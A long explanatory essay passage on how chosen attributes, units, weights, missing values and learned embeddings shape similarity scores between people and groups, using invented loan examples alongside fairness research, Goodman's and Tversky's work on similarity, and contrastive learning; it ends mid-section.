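# How the choice of attributes and learned representations carries bias into similarity scores between people and groups

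## What is a similarity score between people, and how is it computed?

A similarity score is a number that measures how alike two descriptions are under a fixed rule. Lenders use such scores to compare a loan applicant with past borrowers, medical researchers to compare patients, advertisers to find people who resemble existing customers, and face-recognition systems to compare photographs. The mathematics varies widely, but in each case somebody records certain facts about a person, turns the record into a list of numbers, and applies a formula to two such lists. Bias can enter at each of these steps.

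### From a life to a vector

Ana, an invented loan applicant, has a job, supports her father, and regularly pays her sister back on time. The lender's form records only that she earns 30,000 a year and has held her present job for four years. Each recorded item is an *attribute* (engineers also say "input feature"). The lender counts income in units of ten thousand, so it represents Ana as (3, 4). An ordered list of numbers like this is a *vector*. The vector leaves out her support for her father and her record of repaying her sister, and no formula that takes only the vector can recover those facts.

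Real systems record far more attributes about each person. *Credit Scoring for Micro-Loans* (Dubina, Kang and Suh, 2019) describes a credit score that the company Balancehero built from activity logs in its app. The logs covered purchases, device information, social activity and location, including distance from the nearest village centre. Breaking events down by week, weekday and hour produced about 1,800 attributes per person.

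Dubina and colleagues compared people using a coefficient introduced by the statistician J. C. Gower. For each attribute, the gap between two people is divided by the largest gap anywhere in the data, and the result is subtracted from 1. The similarity score is the average of these values over all attributes. With ten attributes, two people who match on nine and stand at opposite extremes on the tenth score 0.9, as do two people who differ by a tenth of the range on all ten. Dubina and colleagues assumed equal weights for all attributes "to simplify development"; other weights would have changed which people scored as similar.

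### Distance, the Gaussian kernel and cosine similarity

The most familiar way to compare two vectors is the straight-line, or *Euclidean*, distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding entries. Suppose the lender has records of two past borrowers, Ben at (6, 8) and Carla at (4, 3). Ana's distance from Ben is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and her distance from Carla is √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41. Smaller distances correspond to higher similarity scores.

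The *Gaussian kernel* turns the one into the other:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

Here ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the vectors x and y, and σ, the bandwidth, sets how fast the score falls as distance grows. Identical vectors score 1, and vectors that are far apart score close to 0. With σ = 2, Ana and Carla score exp(−2/8) ≈ 0.78, while Ana and Ben score exp(−25/8) ≈ 0.04.

*Cosine similarity* ignores distance and measures the angle between the two vectors, drawn as arrows from zero. Multiply the vectors item by item, add up the products (this sum is the *inner product*, written ⟨x, y⟩), and divide by the two lengths:

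cos(x, y) = ⟨x, y⟩ / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Two arrows score 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For Ana and Carla, the inner product is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the score is 24 / (5×5) = 0.96. For Ana and Ben, the inner product is 3×6 + 4×8 = 50 and the lengths are 5 and 10, so the score is 50 / (5×10) = 1.

| Compared with Ana (3, 4) | Distance | Gaussian kernel, σ = 2 | Cosine similarity |
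|---|---|---|---|
| Ben (6, 8) | 5.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Carla (4, 3) | 1.41 | 0.78 | 0.96 |

So the two rules give different answers about who is most like Ana. Ben has twice her income and twice her years in the job, but the ratio of income to years is the same for both, and the cosine depends only on that ratio. *Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres* (Kulkarni, 2026) warns about this loss of magnitude with a medical example, in which a weak and a strong response to treatment may show the same relative pattern but differ greatly in biological significance.

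The two rules disagree because cosine similarity ignores vector length. If the lender first rescales every vector to length 1, then ‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2cos(x, y), so distance and angle give everyone the same nearest neighbours, as Bouhsine (2026) proves in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*. Ana and Ben would then both be at (0.6, 0.8), and the Gaussian kernel would also rank Ben first.

### Kernels and feature maps

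A *kernel* is a similarity function that equals an inner product after some fixed transformation of the two descriptions:

k(x, y) = ⟨φ(x), φ(y)⟩

The transformation φ is the *feature map*. *Positive Definite Kernels in Machine Learning* (2009) calls a kernel "a disguised dot-product" (dot product is another name for inner product).

*Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (Muandet, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2016) gives a small example in which a feature map φ turns a pair (x₁, x₂) into the triple (x₁², x₂², √2·x₁x₂). Under this map, Ana becomes (9, 16, 12√2) and Carla becomes (16, 9, 12√2). The inner product of their triples is 144 + 144 + 288 = 576, which is the square of their original inner product, 24. A programmer can therefore square the original inner product without building the triples. This shortcut, called the "kernel trick", matters because some useful feature maps have very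 long or even infinitely long outputs. The Gaussian kernel, for example, can be computed without writing out its infinitely long feature map.

A similarity score is a kernel only if it is symmetric and, for any people x₁, …, xₙ and any weights c₁, …, cₙ, the sum of all terms cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) is at least zero. The sum cannot be negative because it is the squared length of the vector c₁φ(x₁) + … + cₙφ(xₙ), where φ is the feature map. Conversely, as Muandet and colleagues note, any feature map produces a valid kernel, which leaves a great deal of freedom in choosing one. Pérez-Rosero, Salazar-Dubois and colleagues (2025), in *Notes on Kernel Methods*, list four standard kernels (linear, polynomial, Gaussian and Laplacian) and observe that they correspond to different notions of similarity on the same data.

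### Embeddings

A résumé or a photograph has no obvious short list of attributes, so engineers train a model to produce the vector. An *embedding*, or learned representation, is the list of numbers the model returns for an input. Training adjusts the model so that inputs its training task treats as related end up with embeddings that are close together. OpenAI's smaller text-embedding model returns 1,536 numbers per text, and its larger one returns 3,072. The company scales these embeddings to length 1 and recommends comparing them with cosine similarity. Ana's vector had one place for income and one for years in the job, but the places in an embedding generally have no such labels, which makes it harder to see what a high score is based on.

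Comparing embeddings still amounts to using a kernel on the original descriptions. Write f for the learned map from description to embedding, and κ for whatever kernel compares the embeddings. The score is

k(x, y) = κ(f(x), f(y))

Since κ is a kernel, it has its own feature map ψ, so k(x, y) = ⟨ψ(f(x)), ψ(f(y))⟩. This matches the definition above, with f followed by ψ as the feature map. If κ is the plain inner product, the formula reduces to ⟨f(x), f(y)⟩, which is how *On the Power of Foundation Models* (2022) defines similarity between two objects. For cosine similarity, ψ divides each vector by its length.

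A learned score therefore has the same limits as a hand-made one. If the learned mapping f sends two people to the same point, they receive identical scores against everybody else, even if their original records differ. f can use only recorded information, although training also changes which recorded differences affect the score.

### Comparing groups

One can extend a similarity score from pairs of people to pairs of groups by scoring every pairing of a member of group P with a member of group Q and taking the mean. The mean may be low because the groups really differ, or because the members of one group are so varied that they hardly resemble each other either.

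*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) deals with this by bringing in the averages inside each group. *Variable Selection in Maximum Mean Discrepancy for Interpretable Distribution Comparison* (2023) gives its square as

MMD² = (average score within P) + (average score within Q) − 2 × (average score across P and Q)

Equivalently, MMD is the distance between two groups' *mean embeddings*. A group's mean embedding is the point found by applying the feature map to every member and averaging the results. "Embedding" here covers any feature map, learned or not. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) treats many common fairness tests as comparisons of one group's average with another's, and shows that MMD is the largest gap that any such test, suitably scaled, could find.

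The kernel determines which differences between groups MMD can detect. Suppose half of group P has held a job for 4 years and half for 6, while in group Q half has held one for 1 year and half for 9. The linear kernel is the inner product, here k(x, y) = xy, and its feature map leaves x unchanged. Each group's mean embedding is therefore its average tenure, which is 5 years for both, so the distance between the groups is zero even though no one in P has the same tenure as anyone in Q.

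Other kernels can detect the difference between P and Q. The polynomial kernel (xy + 1)² also compares the average of the squares, which is 26 in P and 41 in Q. With the Gaussian kernel at σ = 2, the average score is about 0.80 within P, 0.50 within Q and 0.18 across the two groups, which makes MMD² about 0.93. The Gaussian kernel is *characteristic*, meaning that MMD is zero only if the two groups have exactly the same distribution of the recorded attributes. Two groups with the same distribution of job tenure may still differ in everything that the form left out.

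### From a score to a decision

A similarity score such as 0.78 leads to a decision only when someone adds a rule for acting on it. Suppose Ben repaid his loan and Carla defaulted.

The *nearest-neighbour* rule predicts that Ana will have the same outcome as the most similar past borrower. Under the Gaussian kernel this is Carla, so the lender predicts default. Under cosine similarity it is Ben, so the lender predicts repayment. Only the similarity measure differs between the two predictions. A *threshold* is the score above which two people count as a match. With a threshold of 0.5, only Carla matches Ana under the Gaussian kernel, but both borrowers do under cosine similarity. Raising a threshold produces fewer false matches and more missed ones. A *ranking* sorts people by their similarity to a reference point, such as a recruiter's picture of the ideal candidate, so it depends heavily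 on who or what is used as the reference.

Kernel predictors use all past cases at once. Hofer and Mohrenschildt (2026), in *The Confidence Score*, give the general form:

f(x) = α₁k(x, x₁) + α₂k(x, x₂) + … + αₙk(x, xₙ)

Here x is the new person, x₁ to xₙ are the past cases, and f now stands for the predictor. Training sets the weights α, and the sign of the total gives the predicted class. The formula uses similarities in place of attributes. *Simulation assisted machine learning* (Deist, Patti and colleagues, 2019), which was motivated by matching cancer patients with drugs, stresses that the method needs only a new case's similarity to each past case to make a prediction. If those similarities leave out something important, the predictor cannot recover it from anywhere else.

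Dubina and colleagues combined a threshold with a weighted vote. When they built their first model, they knew the repayment outcomes of only 2,200 people and lacked them for hundreds of thousands of others, so they wanted to give some of those others provisional labels. For each unlabelled person, they took the past borrowers above a similarity threshold, counted a default as +1 and a repayment as −1, and averaged these values with the similarities as weights. They assigned no label if the average was close to zero. Without the similarity threshold, the vote for Ana gives (0.78 − 0.04)/(0.78 + 0.04) ≈ 0.9 under the Gaussian kernel, a confident prediction of default. Under the cosine it gives (0.96 − 1)/(0.96 + 1) ≈ −0.02, so she would get no label.

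### Protected attributes, proxies and three senses of bias

A *protected attribute* is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, that law or ethics restricts as a basis for unequal treatment. A *proxy* is an attribute, or a combination of attributes, that carries information about an absent one. In a segregated city, a postcode is a proxy for race. Ferrara (2026) argues in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that deleting the protected attribute does not ensure equal treatment, because proxies still encode it.

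"Bias" has at least three meanings in this literature, and people who argue about a biased score often have different ones in mind.

One kind of bias is statistical, meaning that an estimate is off in a consistent direction because of how the data came about. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so its records over-represent the kind of people its earlier score favoured. Dubina and colleagues reduced this distortion by granting a small share of loans without consulting the score. Chance error is different but can look similar. Ferrara found that standard fairness measures often flag disparities in small subgroups that are essentially noise.

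Bias can also mean that error rates differ between groups. The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a tool US courts use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. As Matsui Smola and Smola recount, the news organisation ProPublica found in 2016 that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The developer, Northpointe, answered that its score was calibrated, meaning that defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate whether they were Black or white.

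Both statements can be true when the groups have different *base rates*, the overall share of people who reoffend. Suppose 80% of people with a high score and 20% of people with a low score reoffend in both groups. In group A, 60 of every 100 people have a high score, compared with 20 of every 100 in group B. Of the 44 people in A who do not reoffend, 12 (27%) have a high score. In B, 4 of 68 (6%) do. No adjustment can fully remove the conflict unless the base rates become equal or prediction becomes perfect. COMPAS is a risk score, not a similarity score, but the same arithmetic applies to any prediction, including one made by a vote among similar past cases.

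The remaining meaning of bias is a record of past injustice. Ferrara gives the example of redlining, in which American lenders refused mortgages in neighbourhoods where Black people lived. A credit model trained on data shaped by redlining may turn down creditworthy minority applicants. This kind of bias can exist without the other two. An applicant whose grandparents could not get a mortgage may have smaller savings, the lender may record those savings accurately, and the formula may correctly score the applicant as similar to people who defaulted.

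## How do the chosen attributes decide who counts as similar, and is any choice neutral?

The choice of formula determined whether Ana most resembled Ben or Carla. The attributes the lender records, and their units, can change the answer just as much even when the formula stays the same. In another invented example, applicant A earns 30,000 a year and has 10 years' experience, B earns 32,000 and has 2 years, and C earns 45,000 and has 10 years. The lender compares them with the Gaussian kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two records and σ is 10.

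### Units, weights and duplicates

With income in thousands, A is at (30, 10), B at (32, 2) and C at (45, 10). The squared distance is 2² + 8² = 68 from A to B and 15² = 225 from A to C, so B is closer to A. If the same incomes are entered in tens of thousands, the squared distance becomes 0.2² + 8² = 64.04 from A to B and 1.5² = 2.25 from A to C, so C is closer.

| Income recorded in | Score, A and B | Score, A and C | A's nearest neighbour |
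|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | 0.71 | 0.32 | B |
| Tens of thousands | 0.73 | 0.99 | C |

If B defaulted on a past loan and C repaid, the nearest-neighbour rule predicts default for A on the first form and repayment on the second.

A change of unit is a change of weight. Write the squared distance as

d² = w₁ × (income gap)² + w₂ × (experience gap)²

with income in thousands. On the first form both weights are 1. The second form divides every income gap by 10, which has the same effect as setting w₁ to 1/100. For any weights, the squared distance is 4w₁ + 64w₂ from A to B and 225w₁ from A to C, so C is the nearer once w₂ exceeds about 3.45 times w₁. A lender who thinks a year of experience matters as much as 1,000 of income gets B. One who thinks it matters as much as 2,000 of income gets C, because the ratio of the weights is then 4.

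Engineers usually try to keep the choice of units from affecting the result by *standardising*. They subtract each attribute's average and divide by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread. For these three applicants, the distance from A is then 2.14 to B and 2.26 to C in any currency, so B is slightly nearer. But standardising is still a choice of weights, because it makes a typical difference in income count as much as a typical difference in experience. Other ways of scaling can give a different order. The Gower coefficient, which scales by the largest gap instead, makes C more similar to A than B is, with scores of 0.50 for C and 0.43 for B.

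The standardised distances also depend on who else has applied. Suppose a fourth person applies, with an income of 120,000 and 6 years' experience. The spread of incomes grows, so the standardised income differences among the other three shrink, and A is now 2.41 from B and 0.41 from C. A has a different nearest neighbour, although the records of A, B and C haven't changed.

Recording nearly the same fact several times also gives it more weight. Suppose the original form, with income in thousands, has separate boxes for years of experience, years since the first job, years of pension contributions and years on a payroll. A and C answer 10 to all four, and B answers 2. The squared distance from A to B is now 4 + 4 × 64 = 260, which gives a score of 0.27. The score for A and C is still 0.32, so C is now closer to A than B is. With standardised attributes, a single duplicate is enough to cause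 this reversal. In a score like Balancehero's, with about 1,800 equally weighted attributes, each aspect of a person's life counts partly in proportion to the number of columns engineers happened to derive from it.

One remedy is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which discounts attributes that rise and fall together. Estimating which attributes do so requires data on many people. If the lender uses only A, B and C, every pair comes out exactly √6 apart, so the distances can't show which applicants are more alike. The same happens with any three people described by two attributes, unless their points lie on one line.

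### What nobody recorded

Analysts can reverse a bad choice of units or weights because the original numbers are still on file. They can't do the same for an attribute that nobody recorded, as a short proof shows.

Write r(u) for the record of person u. Let f be any deterministic map, learned or designed, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, and let κ be any rule for comparing two outputs. Suppose two people u and v have identical records, so r(u) = r(v). Then for every other person w,

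k(u, w) = κ(f(r(u)), f(r(w))) = κ(f(r(v)), f(r(w))) = k(v, w)

The middle step holds because f receives the same input both times. So u and v get the same score against everybody, and any threshold, ranking or vote that uses only those scores treats them alike. The proof works for any function κ, even one that isn't a kernel, and however many examples f was trained on. Training can change the distance between different records, but f still maps identical records to the same point.

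Suppose a fourth borrower, D, also earns 30,000 and has 10 years' experience. A has never missed a rent payment and D misses one most months, but the form doesn't ask about rent, so every score computed from it is the same for A and D. A proxy for rent history elsewhere on the form would not help, because A and D have identical records. Adding random noise would make their scores differ, but the difference would be unrelated to rent.

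More records of the same kind only make estimates of averages more precise. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 past borrowers with this record repaid. Data on another 10,000 such borrowers would refine the 80% estimate, but the lender still wouldn't know which applicants would repay. Even if rent payment would have predicted every outcome perfectly, the best rule available from this form would still get one in five of these people wrong. To fix this, the lender needs rent histories for past borrowers as well as new applicants, because it can learn how rent payment relates to default only from people whose outcomes are known.

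The records of A and C differ slightly. When income is measured in tens of thousands, A and C score 0.99 with each other, so by the geometry of the kernel their scores against any third person differ by at most √(2 − 2k(A, C)) ≈ 0.15. A later map could stretch the small difference between A and C into a large one, but it could not separate A and D, whose records are identical.

Processing can also discard differences that the form captured, and discard more of them for some groups than for others. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) replaces many attributes with a few combinations that preserve as much of the variation as possible, so it loses more detail about people whose attributes vary in an unusual pattern. KM and Jain (2026) report in *Identifying Representational Biases in Datasets Using PCA* that Samadi and colleagues found PCA reconstructed photographs of women's faces less accurately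 than men's, even when the sample had equal numbers of each. KM and Jain's method looks for the split of a dataset that produces the largest gap in reconstruction accuracy, without using group labels. On records of university students, the split mainly followed features of the institution and degree programme that they interpret as stand-ins for socioeconomic disadvantage, and gender mattered less. An engineer who finds such a gap can go back to the full records and compress them differently.

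### Blanks and unequal accuracy

Sometimes the form includes the right attribute but the value is missing. Suppose B's experience is blank. If the lender fills the gap with the average of the other two, 10 years, B's score with A rises from 0.71 to 0.98. If the software treats a blank as zero, the score is 0.59. Comparing A and B on income alone gives 0.98 again. All three methods are common defaults in data software, and whoever chooses one in effect makes up part of B's description.

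Missing values are seldom spread evenly across groups. A lender that can confirm employment only with domestic firms will lack experience data mostly for immigrants. If it fills the gaps with the overall average of 10 years, an immigrant with 1 year of experience and another with 25 are both recorded as having 10, and if their incomes match, they become indistinguishable for the same reason as A and D. Adding a column that marks the value as missing distinguishes them from applicants who really have 10 years. But it also makes all applicants with unconfirmed histories resemble one another, and the column becomes a proxy for being an immigrant.

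A recorded value may be less accurate for one group than for another. Suppose the lender knows experience exactly for people with steady jobs, but its figures for people with casual jobs contain independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation s of 5 years. Two casual workers with the same income and the same actual experience ought to score 1, but their average score is 1/√(1 + 2s²/σ²), or about 0.82. With a match threshold of 0.9, the lender fails to match slightly more than half of such pairs, while it makes no such mistake with steady workers. These unequal error rates are a form of bias, and they arise even though the recorded figures are too high as often as they are too low. If payroll records systematically leave out cash-in-hand jobs, they will also understate casual workers' experience on average.

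### The quality of interest and its recorded stand-in

A lender may use years on a payroll to estimate how reliably somebody will repay, but even accurate numbers could still mislead it if they are a poor stand-in for reliability. Social scientists call the quality of interest, here reliability, a *construct*. *Uniqueness-Aware Feature Engineering for Representing Humans in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Elstner and Potthast, 2026) traces the computing literature on the gap between constructs and recorded attributes. Friedler and colleagues distinguish an idealised "construct space", in which people differ by the qualities that matter, from the observed space of recorded attributes that a system uses. Jacobs and Wallach treat the link between the two as a measurement model, a set of assumptions that can be wrong, and show that mismatches lead to systematic errors and inequities. The sources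 of measurement bias that Suresh and Guttag list include oversimplified constructs, unequal accuracy across groups, and attributes measured differently for different prediction targets.

Similarity scores can mislead because distances in the two spaces need not agree. Suppose two nurses are equally skilled, but one has worked in the country's hospitals for 10 years and the other for 6, after 4 years abroad that the national register does not count. In the register they are 4 years apart, which gives a score of 0.92 if their incomes match. The first nurse is at distance zero from a colleague who has also worked there for 10 years but learned little after the first year. The register is accurate about what it covers, so better records of the same attribute would not change either score.

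Errors of this kind are hard to discover from inside a system. As Elstner and Potthast point out, developers usually evaluate a model against the same attributes they used to build it, so the evaluation cannot show that a missing attribute matters. A system can therefore pass a fairness test because it treats similar records similarly, even if the records misdescribe the people. Leaving information out to prevent bias can also backfire. Elstner and Potthast cite Zając and colleagues, who found that when a project withheld patients' background from the experts labelling X-rays to reduce bias, the labels became noisier because the experts lacked information they would use in a clinic.

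### One list for everybody

Elstner and Potthast try to measure how well a single list of attributes fits different people. Their method starts by asking each person, or somebody who knows the person well, such as a teacher or caseworker, which of the person's characteristics are relevant to the decision. A characteristic's *prevalence* is the share of people who report it. The system keeps only characteristics whose prevalence reaches a threshold τ, on the ground that rarer ones offer too few cases to learn from. A person's *coverage* is the share of their own reported characteristics that the system keeps. (The paper's formal definition is a different ratio, the Jaccard index, which divides the overlap between two lists by everything on either. But with a typical person reporting 29 characteristics and a system that keeps 236, that index could not exceed about 0.12, and the published results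 are plainly shares kept.)

The experiment applied the method to 400 simulated people in four groups, which made up roughly 60%, 25%, 10% and 5% of the population. Of the 570 possible characteristics, 150 were common to all groups, 120 were specific to single groups, and 300 were specific to individuals. A standard classifier then predicted a yes-or-no outcome from the characteristics that the threshold had kept.

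| Threshold τ | Characteristics kept | Average coverage | Coverage in the worst-covered group | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 539 | 98.9% | 98.7% | 68.8% |
| 0.02 | 236 | 91.8% | 70.8% | 71.7% |
| 0.10 | 95 | 70.0% | 54.0% | 67.0% |
| 0.45 | 10 | 20.2% | 19.9% | 51.8% |

Elstner and Potthast set the threshold τ at 0.02, where accuracy was highest. At that setting, members of the largest group kept 93.5% of their characteristics on average, and members of the smallest kept 70.8%. Most of the gap arises because the threshold is a share of the whole population rather than of each group. In a population of 400, 0.02 means 8 people. A characteristic found only in the largest group, which had 237 members, is therefore kept if 3.4% of them report it, while one found only in the smallest group, which had 22, is kept only if 36% do.

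Because τ is a share of the population, collecting more data does not fix this. In a population of 4,000 with the same proportions, the threshold is 80 people. A characteristic reported by a third of the smallest group still falls below it, even though more than 70 people have reported it, which might well be enough to learn from. A rule based on a minimum number of people would keep the characteristic.

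The size of the gap among real applicants is unknown, because Elstner and Potthast built the group-specific characteristics into the simulation. They acknowledge this and present the simulation as a demonstration of the method. Lower coverage also did not clearly lead to worse predictions. Accuracy was 72.7% in the smallest group and 73.4% in the largest, while the group with the highest coverage, 93.9%, had the lowest accuracy, 63.3%. The gain from raising the threshold from 0 to 0.02 was 2.9 percentage points, less than the reported spread of 4.6 points around the higher figure. The method also assumes that everyone lists facts about themselves completely and truthfully, but real people may not know which facts are predictive, and some are better than others at describing their circumstances.

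Elstner and Potthast propose a warning for people whom the list fits badly. The developer would publish the list's coverage of each group before using the system, and each new applicant would learn how much of their own account the system had used. Of 100 simulated newcomers, 79 reported at least one characteristic that nobody in the original population had mentioned. One member of the smallest group had 29 characteristics, of which 20 were on the list, and Elstner and Potthast would flag such a case for human review.

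### Would a complete list be neutral?

Short lists of attributes can favour some people over others, but Satosi Watanabe proved in 1969 that a complete list cannot rank any two people as more alike than any other two. Mathematicians call the result the *ugly duckling theorem*, after Hans Christian Andersen's story, because it implies that a duckling and a swan have as much in common as two swans.

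A property can be treated as the set of things that have it. If the world contains only A, B and C, there are eight possible sets: the empty set, {A}, {B}, {C}, {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} and {A, B, C}. A and B share two properties, {A, B} and {A, B, C}. A and C also share two, as do B and C. The pairs remain equal if shared absences count too. A and B are both absent from the empty set and {C}, so they agree on four of the eight properties, as does every other pair. With n things in the world, a set that contains a given pair may include or exclude each of the other n − 2, so every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² properties.

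A set that seems contrived can still correspond to an ordinary attribute. A has long experience and low pay, B has little experience and low pay, and C has long experience and high pay. "Has at least 5 years' experience" picks out A and C, "earns less than 40,000" picks out A and B, and "has pay in line with experience" picks out B and C. Suppose the form consists of yes-or-no questions about experience (at least 5 years), high pay (at least 40,000) and whether the two go together.

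| Questions on the form | Answers on which A and B differ | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience; high pay | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Experience; pay in line with experience | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| High pay; pay in line with experience | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| All three | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Any two of these answers determine the third, so the four forms hold exactly the same information. They still produce different similarities between people, because the similarities depend on which facts a form records directly and which it leaves to be inferred. When the form includes all three questions, every pair is equally far apart, which is a small example of the theorem.

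The theorem assumes that every possible property counts and that all of them count equally. No working system meets either condition, which is why its scores differ between pairs. The theorem therefore allows for useful scores, but a developer cannot defend them by claiming that they came straight from the facts, without anybody deciding which facts mattered.

### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman drew a more general conclusion from the same arithmetic in "Seven Strictures on Similarity", an essay published in 1970, reprinted in 1972 and translated into French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020). He argues that calling two things similar tells us nothing if it means they share some property, since any two things do, and is always false if it means they share every property, since no two things do. Counting shared properties fails because every pair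 has the same number. If only important properties count, similarity changes with context and interest, because importance does.

Goodman's example is luggage at an airport. An onlooker compares bags by shape, size and colour, the pilot by weight, and the passenger by destination and owner. Which bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them and when. Calling two things similar without naming a respect is like saying that something moves without saying relative to what. Goodman considers similarity the more problematic notion, because naming the respect makes the word "similar" redundant, whereas motion remains a useful notion once we add a frame of reference. Saying that A and C are similar in having 10 years' experience means only that both have 10 years' experience.

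In a related argument about groups, Goodman imagines three discs, one half red and half blue, one half blue and half yellow, and one half yellow and half red. Each pair shares a colour, but no colour appears on all three. Similarly, software that clusters applicants because each resembles the others may produce a group with no trait common to all its members. A lender who describes such a cluster by a single trait will be wrong about some of the people in it.

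### Direction and context

The psychologist Amos Tversky tested how people actually judge similarity. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, represents each thing as a set of features and proposes the *contrast model*:

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

S(a, b) is how similar a is to b, and A and B now stand for the feature sets of a and b. The three terms cover the features they share, those only a has and those only b has. The function f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. If people attend more to whatever they are asked about than to what they compare it with, α is larger than β, and a's similarity to b can differ from b's similarity to a. Suppose a junior employee and a famous executive share 3 notable features, and the junior has 1 other while the executive has 7 others. If f counts features, with θ = 1, α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the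 junior's similarity to the executive is 3 − 0.3 − 0.7 = 2.0, while the executive's similarity to the junior is 3 − 2.1 − 0.1 = 0.8.

Tversky found that people's judgements of how similar two countries are depend on which country is named first. Of 69 Israeli students, 66 preferred the statement "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. Two groups of 77 then rated the similarity of 21 pairs of countries, with the order in each pair reversed between the groups. They gave higher ratings on average when the less prominent country came first. A kernel is symmetric by definition, so it cannot reproduce this difference. That need not be a fault in a lender's score, but checking such a score against human ratings requires care because the order of the names affects the ratings.

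The wording of the task also mattered. Tversky asked one group which of two pairs of countries was more similar and another group which was more different. Given West and East Germany or Ceylon and Nepal, 67% of the first group chose the Germanies as the more similar pair, and 70% of the second group chose them as the more different pair. The students knew more about the two Germanies, so they could draw on more shared features and more distinguishing ones.

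Tversky's best-known evidence about context is less secure. When students chose which of Sweden, Poland and Hungary was most similar to Austria, 49% picked Sweden and 36% Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% picked Sweden and 60% Hungary. Tversky argued that the new option changed how people grouped the countries, and therefore which features they noticed. A simpler possibility is that Norway took votes from Sweden because the two countries are alike. His figures are consistent with this. Sweden and Norway together drew 40% in the second set, against 49% for Sweden alone in the first, a difference of about three people in groups of 35.

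Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, repeated the experiments with larger samples and a plan registered in advance. They found an average effect of 4.75 percentage points. When they asked people to rank all the options, which prevents a new option from splitting the vote, they found no sign of an effect. A replication database entry, FORRT's *Features of similarity*, reports the effect that remained under ranking as a statistically insignificant 0.41% and classes the outcome as mixed. The question is not quite settled, because Tversky had reported that his result held up under ranking, and an earlier experiment by Medin and Kroll found a small effect that way. Still, the large shifts in the Austria example are poor evidence that context alters similarity itself. Context does affect standardised scores, since adding a high earner to the file changed A's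 nearest neighbour through arithmetic alone.

### What can fix the respects?

Several replies to Goodman accept that things are similar only in some respect, but deny that the choice of respect is arbitrary. One appeals to *natural kinds*, groupings that exist whether or not anybody has a use for them. Samples of gold share a density, a melting point and much else, so what we learn from one sample applies to others. W. V. O. Quine argued in 1969 that natural selection has given us a rough innate sense of such likenesses, which science refines. This reply works well for chemistry but much less well for a credit form, whose attributes (income, job title, years on a payroll) come from the practices of employers and tax offices and would be different if those practices were.

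Task relevance is a better defence of the lender. Goodman describes three glasses, of water, hydrochloric acid and water dyed red. The first two look alike, but a thirsty person should group the first with the third. Once we know the task, some respects are right and others are dangerously wrong. A lender can likewise test whether a year of experience or 1,000 of income predicts default better, and set the weights accordingly. Some lists and weights will predict better than others, which answers the charge that the choice is arbitrary. But fitting the list to a purpose doesn't make it neutral. A and C are alike if the question is who could train new staff, while A and B are alike if it is who could afford a given monthly payment. Somebody has to pick the question and decide whether differences that help predict the answer should count, which is the problem of choosing a fairness metric.

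In the most detailed reply to Goodman, which comes from psychology, Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) agree in *Respects for Similarity* that similarity is flexible, but argue that it varies in systematic ways. For example, people judge a raccoon and a snake to be more alike when someone mentions pets, and beginners group physics problems by surface features while experts group them by the underlying principle. Goodman also neglects that most judgements combine many properties, and that how people combine them affects the result even when the properties are well chosen. *The role of similarity in categorization* similarly argues that similarity is constrained enough to explain many categories at least partly.

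Medin and colleagues' central claim is that comparing two things helps determine the respects in which people judge them similar. Someone comparing England with the United States may think of football for England and basketball for the United States, then check whether each sport is also played in the other country. People also have to decide which parts correspond, such as whether a man in a striped shirt matches a man in striped trousers because both wear stripes. Medin and colleagues think people settle this by looking for a consistent overall alignment, much as they do when they interpret an analogy.

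A Gaussian kernel compares two loan applicants only on attributes that were chosen before either of them applied. It subtracts each entry in one applicant's record from the same entry in the other's, and the people who designed the application form decided what those entries would be. A loan officer who interviews both applicants might add attributes during the comparison. After hearing that one applicant repays her sister on time, the officer can ask whether the other has debts to relatives.

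## What does representation learning change?

A loan officer can ask for facts that the form left out, but a trained model has no way to obtain them. Training can, however, enlarge, shrink or remove a recorded difference, often without anyone deciding that it should.

### What training can recover

On the yes-or-no form that asks only about experience and high pay, B and C differ on both answers, while A differs from each of them on one. Yet B and C are the two whose pay is in line with their experience. If mismatched pay predicts default, B and C should be close together, but no choice of weights makes them the closest pair. If the questions have weights w₁ and w₂, the squared distance is w₁ from A to B, w₂ from A to C and w₁ + w₂ from B to C.

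A neural network trained on past borrowers can learn the combination and put B and C at the same point, even if nobody thought to ask whether pay matches experience. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) reports training small networks on a harder version of the same problem, in which the answer depends on whether an odd number of four yes-or-no inputs are yes. Knowing three of the inputs tells you nothing about the answer, but the networks reached perfect accuracy on examples they had not seen in training.

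### The pairs declared alike

Engineers train many embedding models without outcomes such as repayment or default. In *contrastive learning*, they make two randomly altered versions of each photograph or text, called a *positive pair*, and train the network to place these close together and versions of different originals far apart. For photographs, the alterations are typically random crops and colour shifts.

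Johnson, El Hanchi and Maddison (2022), in *Contrastive Learning Can Find An Optimal Basis For Approximately View-Invariant Functions*, worked out which similarity this training approximates. Write p(x) for the probability of drawing version x, and p(x, x′) for the probability of drawing x and x′ as a positive pair. The *positive-pair kernel* is

K(x, x′) = p(x, x′) / (p(x) p(x′))

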